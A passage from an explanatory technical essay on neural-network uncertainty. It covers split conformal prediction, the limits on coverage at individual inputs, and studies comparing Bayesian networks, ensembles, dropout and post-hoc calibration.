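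On six of nine standard datasets, this method had a clearly better likelihood than an ensemble of five mean-variance networks, but it had a worse one on the yacht data. The ensemble's calibration errors were large on seven of the nine datasets, which suggests that its variances had not been rescaled. Rescaling them might remove part of the method's advantage.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction gives a coverage guarantee without assuming that the noise is normal or that the network is any good. With 99 held-out points, a 95% band takes three steps:

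1. Train the network on the rest of the data.
2. Calculate the absolute error |y − μ(x)| at each held-out point and sort the errors.
3. Take the 95th smallest error, q, and use μ(x) ± q as the band for every new input.

With 99 held-out errors, q is the 95th smallest, and a new outcome adds a hundredth error. If the held-out and new points are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than q. For n held-out points, q is the error with rank 0.95(n + 1), rounded up. A network that predicts poorly still gets the stated coverage, but its band is wide.

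The guarantee holds on average over possible held-out sets and new points. For one held-out set of 99 points, the true coverage typically differs from 95% by about 2.2 percentage points, and for 999 points by about 0.7. Exchangeability holds if the engineer splits one dataset at random, but it generally fails if the new data come from a later year or another hospital.

In the two-halves data, with an accurate mean and many held-out points, q approaches 0.494. This gives the constant band from the earlier coverage example, whose coverage is right overall but wrong in each half. A common refinement divides each error by the predicted σ(x) before sorting, then multiplies the chosen ratio by σ(x) for the new input. This recovers the true noise band when the predicted σ(x) has the right pattern. With the reversed prediction from the first table, the band still covers 95% overall, but in the quiet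 half it is ±1.48, more than seven times too wide.

Jordahn and colleagues included both versions in their comparison, and each covered 95% of outcomes on average across the 13 targets. But a version of their variance output that combined all the layers covered only 93% and still ranked first by interval score, which also rewards narrow bands.

### Why no method can promise coverage at every input

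*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The doctor's 95% bands could contain the true value for 95% of patients overall but miss it for every patient under 25, if such patients are rare enough.

Earlier proofs by Vladimir Vovk and by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman rule out a useful guarantee for every individual input. If the inputs are continuous, any method that gives 95% coverage at every input, whatever the distribution of the data, must produce bands of infinite average width at almost every input. This is because the held-out data almost never include a given input exactly, and without further assumptions, outcomes there could be distributed differently from those nearby.

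Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage in every subgroup that contains at least 10% of patients. A 99.5% band meets it because the band misses only 0.5% of patients, and even if all of them belonged to one tenth of the population, they would make up only 5% of that group. For normal noise, this band is 43% wider than a 95% band. They proved that no method can do substantially better for all distributions. Guarantees are possible for a limited family of groups, such as groups of similar patients.

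*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility proofs for the average outcome at an input, which a credible band is meant to contain. These limits also apply to Bayesian networks. They get narrow bands at individual inputs by using a prior and likelihood that restrict the form of f and the noise, and the coverage is only as reliable as those assumptions.

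### Do the repairs make Bayesian training unnecessary?

*Bayesian Neural Network Versus Ex-Post Calibration For Prediction Uncertainty* (Borgohain, Ackermann and Loaiza-Maya, 2022) is an early direct comparison of the two approaches on classification tasks. It covers small networks trained on 20 real datasets and one simulated one. The Bayesian network used variational inference. The ordinary network's probabilities were either left uncorrected or adjusted by logistic, beta or isotonic calibration. The Bayesian network ranked best on average by log score (2.10), followed by beta calibration (2.67), no correction (2.76), logistic calibration (3.19) and isotonic calibration (4.29). Only its lead over isotonic calibration was clearly significant.

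Some of that lead came from ordinary networks that had failed to train. On the image segmentation data, which has seven equally common classes, all four versions of the ordinary network scored 0.410. That is exactly the loss from ignoring the input and always giving the chosen class a probability of 1/7. The same happened on two other datasets. Without these three datasets, the Bayesian network's average rank is 2.28 and beta calibration's is 2.44. However, the Bayesian network did not use the calibration data, which gave the other methods about 20% more examples.

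*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (Gibson, 2025) compared a Bayesian network fitted by MCMC with a bootstrap that approximates the effect of reweighting the training examples and tunes the amount of variation on held-out data. On ten test functions, the 90% bands from both methods covered 86% of outcomes on average. The bootstrap had the better average log score (−2.22 against −2.56), but MCMC scored better on seven of the functions. The paper's text gives the Bayesian network's coverage as around 55%, which contradicts its table. With about 20 test points per function, the results don't convincingly show that either method is better.

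Conformal prediction has achieved better coverage than less compute-intensive approximations. In *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026), a study of physics simulations with a 90% coverage target, Monte Carlo dropout reached 77%, an ensemble of five networks 52%, and conformal bands about 89%. The paper concludes that the ensemble needs many more members, but adding members would mainly make the estimate of the spread more precise, not widen the spread. Multiplying the spread by a factor found on held-out data would address the problem more directly.

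If data are plentiful and new inputs resemble the old ones, these results give little reason to use Bayesian training just to correct a band's width, because a few hundred held-out outcomes can be used to correct it after training. None of these comparisons measured whether a Bayesian network would recover the pattern of the noise better.

### Small datasets and unfamiliar inputs

*Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) notes that Bayesian inference is automatically calibrated on average over datasets generated from its own prior and likelihood. A Bayesian band therefore needs correction only if the prior or likelihood is wrong or the computation is inaccurate.

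Holding data back is also a problem when the dataset is small. A 95% conformal band needs at least 19 held-out points, and with exactly 19 it uses the largest error. Its true coverage then typically differs from 95% by nearly five percentage points. In the earlier example, a Bayesian model can use all 100 observations to estimate the noise to within about 7%, which changes coverage by about two points if the noise is normal. A 99% conformal band needs 99 held-out points, almost a third of the yacht dataset. Full conformal prediction avoids the split by using all the data for both fitting and calibration, but it takes much more computation.

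This advantage depends on the likelihood and the approximation. Laves and colleagues found that the bands from dropout were consistently too narrow on medical images, and warned that approximate Bayesian methods can overfit small datasets. Small datasets also make it hard to tell which method is better. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained six methods on 30 to 500 examples, drawing 50 training sets of each size. With 50 examples from the building-energy data, dropout had a better CRPS than an ensemble, but with 200 it had a worse one. None of the six methods used MCMC.

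The Bayesian argument is stronger for inputs far from the data, because held-out points from the same source provide no outcomes there. Bramlage and Curio tested their variance network on depth estimation, using mirrored photographs as unfamiliar inputs. They measured how reliably each method gave the unfamiliar images higher uncertainty, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The variance network scored 0.79 and an ensemble scored 0.97. Adding altered images to its training examples greatly improved the variance network, but this requires the engineer to anticipate what unfamiliar inputs will look like. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed, 2026) cites a study of soil measurements in which dropout gave wider and more reliable bands than the bootstrap on data outside the training domain.

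These results support estimating model uncertainty, but not using MCMC in particular to do it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did worse than ensembles on corrupted photographs. In the Sandia tests, the width of the MCMC band in the data gap depended heavily on network size.

The two approaches can also be combined. In *Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization* (2026), dropout alone missed its 80% coverage target, but conformal bands built on dropout's uncertainty reached it on most datasets and still varied in width. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) interprets this kind of correction as repairing a Bayesian posterior whose assumptions are wrong. For example, suppose a Bayesian network predicts a standard deviation of 0.15 near the data and 1.0 in a gap. If held-out errors near the data show that 0.15 should be 0.2,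 the correction multiplies every prediction by 1.33, so the one in the gap rises to 1.33. The held-out errors support the change near the data, but the width in the gap still depends on the prior.
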